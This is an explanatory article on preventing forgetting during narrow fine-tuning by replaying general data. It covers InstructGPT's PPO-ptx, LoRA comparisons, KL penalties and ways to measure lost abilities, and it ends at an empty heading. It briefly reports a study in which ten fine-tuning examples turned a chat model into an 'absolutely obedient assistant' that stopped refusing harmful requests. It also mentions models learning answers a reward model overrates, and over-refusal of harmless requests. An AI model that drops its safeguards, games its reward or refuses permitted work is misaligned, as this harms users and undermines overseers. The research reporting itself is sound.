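# Mixing general instruction and pretraining data into behavioral fine-tuning sets to prevent forgetting

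## What it means to mix general data into a narrow fine-tuning set

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. Most of the model's languages, facts and programming ability come from this stage. In instruction tuning, developers continue training on requests paired with good answers, so that the model answers a question when it might otherwise just continue the text. Narrow fine-tuning is a later and much shorter round of training on a small set of examples, the target data, that all teach one target behavior, such as a persona, a character trait or a policy on what to refuse.

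Narrow fine-tuning often damages abilities that the target data doesn't cover. A common remedy is replay, training on general data alongside the target data so the model keeps its earlier abilities. The general data can be pretraining text, general instructions with answers, or ordinary chat.

Suppose a team has a working chat model (the initial model) and 2,000 conversations in which an assistant speaks as a blunt, terse mechanic. At about 300 tokens each, the conversations total about 600,000 tokens. The team wants the model to adopt the mechanic's voice but still write French and fix Python, which none of the conversations involve. If the fine-tuned model scores lower than the initial model on such abilities, the drop is called forgetting. When the training was meant to make a model behave as wanted, people also call the loss of general ability an alignment tax, a term OpenAI used for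 the losses it measured in InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model.

### Why the persona data leave everything else unprotected

Training lowers a loss, which for each token in the target data is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The target loss is the average over these tokens, all of which come from the 2,000 conversations. Two versions of the model that give the mechanic's lines the same probabilities therefore have the same target loss, even if only one still conjugates French verbs correctly.

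This would be harmless if the mechanic's voice had weights to itself, but the model uses largely the same weights for every answer. An update that makes curt replies more likely therefore shifts probabilities on other prompts as well. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, give an approximation for the damage. Write d for the change in the weights. Pretraining leaves a model near a minimum of its pretraining loss, where the slope is roughly zero, so the first-order term drops out and a second-order term remains:

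rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ dᵀHd

Here H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the pretraining loss curves in each direction. A long step in a flat direction costs almost nothing, while a short step in a steep one can cost a lot. The target loss carries no information about which directions are steep. (A chat model has also gone through instruction tuning, so it no longer sits exactly at that minimum, and the approximation is looser for the persona case.)

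Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured this drift in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on single domains, such as the Enron emails or arXiv papers, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of target text. Without replay, the pretraining loss rose throughout training. Small models forgot more, as did those with larger target sets. The mechanic's 600,000 tokens is near the bottom of that range, but the study used domain text, not personas, so it is only indirect evidence for the team.

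### Full fine-tuning and LoRA are both exposed

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) looks safer because the original weights stay fixed. For a weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (m × r) and A (r × n), and the model computes with W₀ + sBA, where s is a fixed scale. If m and n are both 4,096 and r is 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers for that matrix instead of 16.8 million.

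But the adapted model always uses the sum of W₀ and BA, whether the prompt is in French or about brake pads. The persona loss constrains BA's effect on the French prompt no more than it would constrain the effect of a full update. The team can restore the initial model by switching off the adapter, but this also removes the mechanic persona, so they still don't have a model that can both play the mechanic and write French.

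Researchers disagree about how much protection LoRA gives in practice. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found a clear advantage after instruction tuning on code, where LoRA scored 0.509 on the abilities the researchers wanted to keep and full fine-tuning scored 0.414. In mathematics, at a higher rank r, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.567 and 0.559. LoRA may forget less only because it learns less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) partly addresses this possibility by comparing models that fit the new task equally well. LoRA still forgot less in general, but it forgot more at large learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each weight update).

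Liu and colleagues then varied the learning rate for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. For every LoRA checkpoint in their GPT-2-small experiments, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much, as long as full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. Their test on the larger Llama-2-7B supported the same conclusion. They could also reproduce Biderman and colleagues' earlier result by keeping only the learning rate at which each method learned best. Two further results count against relying on LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports comparable forgetting under both methods, and in *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA learned less and forgot more in a test on mathematical text.

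LoRA is still a reasonable choice. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compared six adapter methods, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and found that plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. But the case for relying on LoRA alone to prevent forgetting is weak, and the learning rate seems to matter at least as much. These experiments trained models on mathematics, code, translation and text classification, so applying their results to a persona is an extrapolation. The argument about the loss still applies, because whatever the target data, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning adds a term that rises when the model's other answers get worse.

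### Mixing as a penalty on forgetting

Replay adds such a term. Suppose that each time the training program needs an example, it draws from the general data with probability p and from the target data with probability 1 − p. The number p is the mixing fraction, the share of the training mixture that is general data. The expected loss on a draw is the average of the two cases, each weighted by how often it comes up:

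mixture loss = (1 − p) × target loss + p × general loss

Bethune and colleagues write down this identity for pretraining text and interpret the second term as a regularizer, that is, an added penalty that steers training away from unwanted solutions. The algebra is the same for any general data. Dividing by 1 − p leaves the minimum where it was and shows how strong the penalty is:

target loss + p/(1 − p) × general loss

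At p = 1% the general loss has a weight of about 0.01 relative to the target loss. At 10% the weight is 0.11, and at 50% it is 1.

Rewarding good predictions on general text amounts to penalizing forgetting. The initial model's general loss is a fixed number, so subtracting it from the second term changes no gradient. The second term then equals the rise in general loss since fine-tuning began, which is forgetting measured in loss. The penalty is also selective, because the general examples counteract steps towards the mechanic's voice that would raise the general loss but have little effect where that loss is flat.

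The penalty protects only the skills that the general data exercise, so English encyclopedia articles may do little to preserve the model's Python skills. If the general data differ much from what the initial model learned from, the penalty also pushes the model to learn the new text rather than keep what it had.

The mixing fraction also needs a unit. Suppose the team adds 500 general documents of 1,200 tokens each to its 2,000 conversations. The mixing fraction is 20% if counted in examples but 50% if counted in tokens, since each side contributes 600,000 tokens. The training program determines which figure belongs in the identity. A program that averages the loss over all tokens in a batch applies the token share, while one that first averages within each example applies the example share. For this dataset, a recipe that gives "20% general data" with no unit could therefore mean a penalty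 of 0.25 or 1.

### A separate general batch with its own weight

The other way to set up replay keeps the two kinds of data apart. At each step the program computes the loss on a batch of target data and on a batch of general data, multiplies the second by a replay weight λ, and adds them:

total loss = target loss + λ × general loss

Marek and colleagues use this form in most of their experiments. In expectation, it is equivalent to the mixture with λ in place of p/(1 − p), apart from an overall scale that acts much like a change of learning rate. Unlike p, λ sets the strength of the penalty independently of how much general data the program processes. In their mathematics experiment they set λ to 10, and by default their general batch was a quarter of the size of the target batch. With those settings, one sequence in five is general, but the penalty is as strong as in a mixture that is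 91% general. The estimate is noisier, however, because a few examples are weighted heavily.

Separate batches also guarantee that every update includes some general data. With random mixing at p = 1% and a batch of 32 examples, about 72% of batches would contain none. But a single mixed batch is simpler and can be faster, and Marek and colleagues switched to one to minimize training time.

A separate batch makes it easy to use a different loss on the general data, and the usual candidate is KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far one model's next-token probabilities have moved from another's. For each possible token, take the initial model's probability, multiply it by the logarithm of the ratio between the initial and the new probability, and sum the results. Suppose only two tokens are possible after some question, and the initial model gives "yes" 0.8 and "no"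 0.2. If the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5, the divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

The KL divergence would be zero if the predictions had not changed. If the fine-tuned model gives "yes" 0.99 and "no" 0.01, the divergence is 0.43, more than twice the value in the first example. "Yes" is still the more likely answer, so a test that scores only the top answer would show no change. The divergence is large when the fine-tuned model gives almost no probability to an option that the initial model considered plausible. It also depends on the order in which the models are compared, and swapping them in the first example gives 0.223. When KL divergence is used as a replay loss, it trains the model to match its own earlier predictions, whereas the ordinary next-token loss trains it to predict the text.

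### Where replay comes from

Replay is older than language models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, and then on the sums that involve a two. Accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials of the second, to 1% after five more, and to zero by 15 trials, according to French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. Researchers traced the collapse to the network's shared weights and found that mixing some old items in with the new ones, called rehearsal, made it less severe. In 1995 Anthony Robins showed that rehearsal could work without the old items. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs and rehearsed those pairs, an early relative of self-generated replay, in which the initial model writes the replay data. *Experience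 Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) applied replay to agents that learn a series of game-like tasks by trial and error. Its method, CLEAR, trains on half new and half stored experience and adds a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to its past behavior. On a puzzle with keys and doors, training on three tasks in rotation gave an average score of 10.9 without CLEAR and 18.1 with it, compared with 19.9 for a network trained on the puzzle alone. With stored experience only, the score dropped to 13.4.

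### Three decisions for the team

The team with the mechanic has to choose which general data to add. It could use pretraining text, general instructions with answers, or replies that the initial model writes itself. The choice matters because protection against forgetting depends on what the replayed material preserves from earlier learning. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) makes this point about rehearsal in general.

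The amount of data mixed in differs widely between studies. Bethune and colleagues found that 1% pretraining text was enough to prevent forgetting in their domain experiments, while Rolnick and colleagues settled on half. For 2,000 conversations, counted in examples, 1% means adding about 20 general examples and half means adding 2,000.

Finally, the team has to decide how much of the mechanic persona it is willing to give up. Enough general answers in an ordinary assistant's voice might teach the model to drop the mechanic's voice. A team that trains a refusal policy has a similar problem. Ordinary requests with helpful answers may protect the model against over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), but they could also weaken the refusals the team wanted.

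## How InstructGPT mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning

OpenAI had to make the same three decisions when it trained InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the settings that worked and several that didn't. OpenAI wanted the model to answer requests the way paid labelers preferred, which is a far broader behavior than speaking in a mechanic's voice. It taught much of this behavior by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from the scores they receive. Because of these differences, the mechanic team can reuse OpenAI's reasoning more safely than its numbers.

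OpenAI started from GPT-3, a pretrained model, in versions of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. It first fine-tuned them on written demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Labelers also ranked different answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter network, the reward model, to predict their preferences as a single score. In the last stage, the model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) made high-scoring answers more likely.

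After the first runs of this last stage, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension. The researchers responded by also training on GPT-3's pretraining text throughout the stage. They called this version PPO-ptx.

### The three terms of the objective

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) writes out the quantity that PPO-ptx maximizes. With the symbols replaced by words, it is

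average over answers of [reward − β × log(new probability / supervised probability)] + γ × average over pretraining text of [log new probability]

The new probability is what the model in training assigns to an answer or a text, and the supervised probability is what the model from the demonstration stage assigns to the same answer.

The term with β is a KL penalty. Suppose the reward model scores an answer at 1.5, and the new model is 20 times as likely to write that answer as the supervised model was. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so at OpenAI's default β of 0.02 the penalty is 0.06 and the net score is 1.44. OpenAI added the penalty because a model can learn to write answers that the reward model overrates, and staying near the supervised model limits this. But OpenAI computed the penalty only on answers to customer prompts, so it doesn't directly limit what the model does with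 other text.

The last term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so γ plays the same role as the replay weight λ. When γ is zero, the method is plain PPO. OpenAI set γ to 27.8, which isn't comparable to the λ of 10 that Marek and colleagues used for mathematics. In supervised fine-tuning, λ balances two losses in the same units, whereas γ in PPO-ptx balances a loss against a reward whose scale depends on the reward model. There is therefore no reason to expect 27.8 to produce the same balance in a supervised run.

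### How each update combined the two kinds of data

Ouyang and colleagues began replay before reinforcement learning. To make the starting models for PPO, they trained GPT-3 on the demonstrations for two epochs (passes through the data) with 10% pretraining data mixed in. They give no unit for the 10%. They also tried 0% and 50%, and a single epoch. The 10% setting stood out, although PPO's results didn't seem very sensitive to the choice.

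This supervised step is the part of the recipe most like the mechanic team's plan. But the researchers chose 10% because it helped the later reinforcement learning, so that figure is weak evidence about how much general data is needed to prevent forgetting in a purely supervised run.

The reinforcement learning stage ran for 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one answer. The model saw each prompt about eight times. For every episode, the program also drew eight random examples from GPT-3's pretraining data, about 2 million in all. The mixing fraction, counted in examples, was 89%.

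InstructGPT's training program replayed pretraining text in a separate batch alongside the reinforcement learning data. It paired each minibatch of 64 episodes with 512 pretraining examples, or eight for each episode. It computed the PPO gradient (the direction in which to change the weights to raise the reward), then computed the gradient for the pretraining text and multiplied it by 27.8. It added the two together before changing the weights.

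The pretraining text also seems to have made training more stable. In a sweep of learning rates for the two smaller models, every plain PPO run with a rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged, meaning that training broke down. PPO-ptx was less sensitive to the learning rate.

### What the pretraining text restored

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage can't answer. DROP requires counting, comparison and arithmetic over a paragraph. Both use F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. Translation uses BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The HellaSwag score is the share of scenes for which the model picks the right continuation. Few-shot prompts include worked examples, which zero-shot prompts omit. The "supervised only" model trained on the demonstrations for 16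 epochs, and its listed settings include no pretraining mix.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English | few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
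| DROP | zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English | zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.807 |

With few-shot prompts, the pretraining text recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which makes sense because the task, picking a likely continuation, is close to the pretraining objective.

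The zero-shot results are less encouraging. PPO-ptx recovered 78% of the loss on SQuADv2 and 69% on translation, but only 15% on DROP. The smaller models did even worse. At 6 billion parameters, zero-shot DROP was 19.96 for GPT-3, 12.34 after PPO and 10.64 after PPO-ptx, so the score was slightly lower with pretraining text than without it. On zero-shot SQuADv2, adding pretraining text made almost no difference at either of the smaller sizes.

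Part of the zero-shot gap may come from answer format. If the reference answer to a DROP question is "25 to 44", a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses F1 for the extra words even when it picks the right age group. Worked examples show the model which format to use, which would explain why DROP scores recover so much better in the few-shot rows. But the scores alone don't show whether the model lost an ability or only changed its style.

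The supervised column matters most to the mechanic team because it shows forgetting after ordinary fine-tuning on a behavior. Few-shot translation scores fell by almost five points and zero-shot DROP scores by almost twelve, but few-shot DROP scores didn't fall.

### A stronger KL penalty did not do the same job

The original objective already contained a term that held the model near its starting point, so a simpler remedy was to raise its coefficient, β. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model with γ at zero, raising β as far as 2.0, which is 100 times the default. They measured the penalty against GPT-3, the model whose abilities they wanted to recover. In the earlier example, that increase turns a penalty of 0.06 into one of 6, far more than the reward of 1.5. The reward on held-out prompts fell sharply, and performance on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully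 recover. Another alternative to replay is to average the trained weights with the initial model's.

The InstructGPT paper concluded that the pretraining data themselves were critical, probably because the pretraining term acts on a much wider range of text than the KL penalty. The KL penalty compares the models on answers to customer prompts, and a model can stay close to GPT-3 there while drifting on passages and translations.

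A later experiment fits this explanation. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) trains a language model by reinforcement learning and also uses it for helper steps that it is prompted but not trained to do. As training went on, the model got worse at following those prompts, and the score collapsed to zero in every run. The researchers then added KL penalties on the model's outputs for the helper steps, which covered the abilities it had been losing, and the collapse stopped. This made longer training possible, but the extra training didn't notably improve the final result.

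*RL's Razor* (2025) found that, across its experiments, models forgot more the further their answers on the new task moved from the base model's, as measured by KL divergence. If that held everywhere, a strong enough KL penalty on customer prompts should have protected GPT-3's reading comprehension. The study also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when both do equally well on the new task. In OpenAI's results, plain PPO scored below the supervised model in seven of the table's eight rows, but the two models hadn't learned the target behavior equally well. Labelers preferred PPO's answers, so PPO had learned more of it.

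The tasks and models differ enough that both findings could be right in their own settings. But OpenAI compared the two remedies on the same model, which was not the aim of *RL's Razor*. For a team that can obtain suitable general data, OpenAI's result is a reason to add that data rather than rely on a KL penalty on the target prompts.

The KL penalty still helped in PPO-ptx. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with a KL coefficient β of 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

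### The weight and the amount of pretraining text

OpenAI tested a range of values for γ on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Values of 20 or more recovered the performance lost on SQuADv2 and DROP, the two tests the researchers used for tuning. The predicted reward fell as γ rose, which shows the trade-off between the target behavior and general abilities. Labelers' ratings, though, hardly changed with the exact value of γ. The reward model's scores may have reflected differences that people didn't notice or care about.

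The same weight, 27.8, worked well for models from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, so OpenAI could tune it on a small model and keep it for the large one. However, this was only one recipe on one family of models.

The researchers then held γ constant and varied the number of pretraining examples per episode, so extra examples only made the pretraining term's gradient less noisy.

| Pretraining examples per episode | What OpenAI observed |
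|---|---|
| 4 | The pretraining loss often rose throughout training |
| 8 | Training took twice as long as without pretraining text |
| 32 | Labeler ratings looked better in preliminary runs, but training took several times as long |

OpenAI chose 8 as a compromise. At 4, the model often kept getting worse at predicting pretraining text, even though the penalty was nominally as strong as at 8. This suggests that giving a handful of general examples a very large weight to save computing time is risky. It is unclear how far this applies to a supervised persona run, since PPO's gradients are already noisy.

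Replay also didn't prevent forgetting indefinitely. The researchers doubled the training run to 512,000 episodes and repeated it with three random seeds. The 1.3-billion-parameter model started above GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2, then fell slightly below it. A check halfway through would have missed the decline. They also found no benefit from training that model beyond 256,000 episodes.

### What the mixing cost

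The clearest drawback was the added training time. Even so, the full reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), while GPT-3's pretraining had used 3,640. A developer of OpenAI's size can afford to double a stage that uses under 2% as much computing as pretraining. A small team that didn't pay for the pretraining will care more about the doubling.

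The pretraining updates did little harm to the target behavior. Ouyang and colleagues report that the updates caused no large change in labelers' preferences, and labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, plus or minus 3 points. On prompts that customers had originally written for GPT-3, PPO-ptx did slightly worse than plain PPO at the larger sizes. The behavior may have held up partly because it is broad. Web text contains plenty of questions and explanations, and nothing in it plainly contradicts giving a helpful answer. The result may not extend to a narrow persona, such as a particular terse mechanic, because web text contains very little that sounds like him and OpenAI's experiments didn't include a persona.

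The method looks worst on truthfulness. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. With TruthfulQA's standard question-and-answer prompt, the share of answers that were both true and informative changed as follows.

| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.193 | 0.524 | 0.285 |
| 6 billion | 0.186 | 0.574 | 0.464 |
| 175 billion | 0.251 | 0.752 | 0.689 |

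At the smallest model size, adding pretraining text erased most of PPO's gain. This is probably because web text contains the same misconceptions, so the model relearns them when it trains on that text again, but the researchers didn't test this.

The scores come from automatic judges, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge overstated PPO's gains, so some of PPO-ptx's apparent loss may not be real. The result also depends on the prompt. When the 175-billion-parameter models were instructed to answer "I have no comment" unless they were certain, PPO-ptx scored higher than PPO, at 0.494 against 0.382. But at the smallest model size, human judges also rated PPO-ptx slightly worse than GPT-3, so the loss there seems real.

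Pretraining text can bring back tendencies unrelated to skill, because the pretraining term rewards the model for predicting the text, whatever it contains. CrowS-Pairs presents pairs of sentences that differ in the group they describe, and OpenAI measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two. A higher number means a more even split, which the researchers treated as less bias. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 scored 0.410, PPO 0.326 and PPO-ptx 0.413. The two smaller models also returned almost exactly to GPT-3's values. This return was desirable on CrowS-Pairs but undesirable on TruthfulQA.

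The InstructGPT researchers warn that mixing in pretraining data may make unwanted behaviors more likely if the data contain them, and they suggest filtering out toxic text or adding synthetic instructions. A team training a refusal policy should take this warning seriously, because unfiltered web text can contain the kind of material the policy is meant to keep out of the model's answers.

### What became of the pretraining term

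Few developers outside the large laboratories have the pretraining data of the model they are fine-tuning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which trains models for safety, instead computes the same kind of loss on its supervised fine-tuning examples and adds it to the reinforcement learning loss with a weight γ. The paper still calls this the "PTX loss", although the data are prompts with answers rather than pretraining text. The added term protects what the model learned in supervised training but does much less to protect abilities that only pretraining text exercises.

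The Chinese company Moonshot AI used the term at a much larger scale in training Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers hand-selected high-quality samples and trained on them through an auxiliary PTX loss during reinforcement learning, to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of tasks in that stage. They say the term substantially improved generalization across domains, but the claim is hard to assess because their description of the term gives neither its weight nor a comparison with a run that left it out.

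In one respect, Kimi K2 needed such a term more than InstructGPT did. Like InstructGPT's, its objective penalizes the ratio between the new probability and an older one, but the older probability comes from the previous version of the model in training. This limits how far the model moves in one step but doesn't stop it from drifting far from its starting point over many steps. The hand-selected samples stay fixed, so training on them can pull the model back.

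The reinforcement learning formula in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the successor to Kimi K2, has no PTX term. Moonshot may still have used one, since the main formula for Kimi K2 also omitted the term and the developers described it separately as an addition. They report one case in which specialized training left other abilities intact. After reinforcement learning on visual tasks, scores on three text benchmarks rose by between 1.7 and 2.2 points, with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, going from 84.7 to 86.4. If reinforcement learning often causes as little forgetting as this, developers have less reason to add a replay term, though it is unclear whether this reasoning has influenced anyone's training recipe.

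Another option is to include the general data in the reinforcement learning. *SafeSearch* (2025) trains search agents, models that look things up before answering, and tries to make them safer without making them less useful. It mixes ordinary prompts and safety prompts in one dataset and rewards the model's answers to both, with a KL penalty but no separate pretraining loss in the stated objective. It mixes them because training for usefulness first and safety afterwards often makes a model less useful. The ordinary prompts serve as replay data, but the model learns from its own answers instead of imitating fixed text. This requires a way to score answers to ordinary prompts, which a team with 2,000 persona conversations and no reward model doesn't have.

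## Measuring what the model has lost and what it has learned

OpenAI could tell what the pretraining text had restored because it had scored GPT-3 and plain PPO on the same tests. The mechanic team needs the same two reference points before it mixes in general data. It should score the initial model on every test it plans to use and fine-tune once on the 2,000 conversations alone. The initial model's scores show how far the fine-tuned model's scores have dropped. The run without general data shows how much of that drop replay prevents and how strong the persona becomes without dilution.

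The team also needs to test the target behavior on prompts that weren't used in training. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) fine-tuned three small chat models on 9,600 questions and answers from each of two technical fields, then tested them on the same facts in new wording. An answer counted as correct only if at least two of three judge models confirmed it. For the mechanic, judges could rate replies to questions about cooking or taxes, which the training conversations don't cover. The team should also run this test on the initial model, since it may already show some of the target behavior. In *InstructReplay*'s biomedical test, the judges confirmed between 57 and 95 of 512 answers before any fine-tuning.

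The panel of general tests should include some abilities that the replay data don't cover. Shi and colleagues replayed instructions, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation, and their five general tests measured mostly the same abilities. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether the protection extends to safety behavior or long documents. If the mechanic team replays English chat and Python, it could also test Spanish to see whether the protection extends beyond the replayed material. Every model should get the same prompts, generation settings and scoring program, because a change in any of these can look like forgetting.

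### A lost ability or a changed way of answering

As with InstructGPT's DROP scores, a lower score can mean that the model has lost an ability or only that it answers differently. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan studied this distinction in a 2024 paper on implicit inference, which *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. Changing the prompt is therefore an easy first check. If the mechanic model fails at French, the team can reword the request or add worked examples.

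In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022), researchers fine-tuned the model mT5 XXL on RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. As the model's accuracy on RTE rose, its scores on trivia questions dropped sharply, and it began answering the questions in a "True/False" style. This happened at the very beginning of fine-tuning.

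Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether a model still had knowledge it seemed to have forgotten. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model for one pass on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model from step 150, and to 96% for the model from the end of fine-tuning on the new people. The retraining data didn't contain the tested facts, so the model must have kept them.

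In their other experiment, which concerns a behavior, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant. Its safety score, the share of harmful requests that don't get a harmful answer, dropped from 100% to 0%. They then had the original model write refusals to ten harmful instructions and trained the fine-tuned model on them for ten passes, which brought the score back to about 99%.

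The safety result is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than the biography result, because training on ten refusals might teach a model to refuse from scratch. A control model that never had the ability would help to show whether the ability was hidden or newly learned. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) includes such a control. It fine-tuned models until they had apparently lost the ability to model stories with a twist, then trained them on such stories again. These models needed fewer examples than a model whose pretraining had contained no twists, and they ended with a lower loss.

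Palit and colleagues found that the timing of the test also matters. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new ones whose answers resembled only the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered even though those facts never reappeared, and then declined slowly. They attribute the collapse to an early shift of the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. The shift favors the new answers but leaves the differences between the old facts mostly intact, and removing it eliminated the collapse. They attribute the later decline to changes to individual facts, which accumulate and do lasting damage.

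A single accuracy score can't distinguish the collapse from lasting damage, so the team should test several checkpoints during training. The biography experiments concern facts, and none of these studies tested whether a persona hides a model's ability to use French or Python in the same way. An ability the model no longer shows is missing for the user, whether it is hidden or lost. But if a new prompt or a few retraining examples bring it back, a small amount of replay may be enough to keep it available.

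### Warning signs in the answers

Many multiple-choice tests don't require the model to write anything. The scoring program takes the listed option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. A model can therefore choose correctly even if it has stopped writing usable answers. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores measured this way barely changed, while scores on tests of written answers collapsed. The panel should therefore include both kinds of test.

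Answer length is an easy warning sign to track. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts presented in answers of about 30 tokens. Afterward, the median reply on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, shrank from 190 words to 20, and the median solution on MATH-500, a mathematics test, shrank from 242 words to 42. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose answers shortened most tended to lose the most accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.84 on three tests.

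The mechanic is supposed to be terse, so the team should track response length separately for casual conversation and for tasks that need working steps or a complete program. An answer of normal length can still be bad. One of Shi and colleagues' replay variants kept mathematics solutions at their original length and still lost 4.3 points.

The team should also count unparseable answers, from which the scoring program can't extract a result, separately from wrong ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, Shi and colleagues report these totals for 1,620 answers across their six combinations of model and field:

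| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unparseable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1,154 | 370 | 96 |
| Fine-tuned without replay | 571 | 328 | 721 |

Unparseable answers rose from 6% to 45%, which explains much of the loss. Accuracy among the parseable answers also fell, from 76% to 64%. This comparison is rough because the two models gave parseable answers to different sets of questions, but it suggests that a more lenient parser wouldn't recover all of the loss.

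Accuracy tests can miss two other problems, over-refusal and persona leakage. To measure over-refusal, the team counts refusals of harmless requests that the initial model answered. Persona leakage occurs when the target behavior appears where it doesn't belong, such as the mechanic's voice in a formal letter to a bank. If a judge model rates leakage, the team needs to know how much its ratings vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures this with a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any difference in the ratings is noise.

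### Why acquisition and forgetting need separate scores

Acquisition is the gain on the target behavior. Like forgetting, it is measured from the initial model's score:

acquisition = new target score − initial target score

forgetting = initial general score − new general score

Shi and colleagues averaged forgetting over five tests and subtracted it from acquisition to get a single score. The score treats a point of new knowledge as worth a point of general ability. The table compares their replay method with RAFT, which trains on refined answers, for Qwen3-4B in engineering. The last column gives forgetting a fifth of the weight.

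| Method | Acquisition | Forgetting | Equal weights | Forgetting × 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 9.96 | 1.40 | 8.56 | 9.68 |
| RAFT | 10.74 | 3.94 | 6.80 | 9.95 |

Replay scores higher than RAFT when forgetting and learning are weighted equally, but RAFT scores higher once the weight on forgetting drops below 0.31. Shi and colleagues report both components and this threshold, so readers can apply a different weight. Choosing a weight is harder for a persona, because there is no natural way to convert between a judge's rating of the mechanic's voice and accuracy on Python. The team should report the two numbers separately and decide before training how much of each it is willing to give up.

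Their forgetting score also counts every gain as zero before averaging. This keeps a gain in mathematics from hiding a loss in French, but it biases the average upward. Suppose fine-tuning changes nothing and each measured difference has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. About half of the tests will show a decline by chance, and the expected score will be 0.4 × 2.8, or about 1.1 points. Adding more tests moves the score toward 1.1, not toward zero. Reporting only the worst result is even more misleading, since the largest decline among five independent tests would average about 3.3 points.

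The remedy is to report the signed change on every test alongside the average. Shi and colleagues checked that their replay method still ranked first in all six settings when gains could offset losses.

Even a signed change combines questions the model lost with others it gained. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts the two separately and corrects for guessing. If a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after training, the correction treats the 30% of wrong answers as unlucky guesses. Three of the four options are wrong, so lucky guesses make up another 10% of answers. By chance, 30% of those would turn wrong the second time, so 3% of all questions would look forgotten even if the model had lost nothing.

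### How small a loss a test can detect

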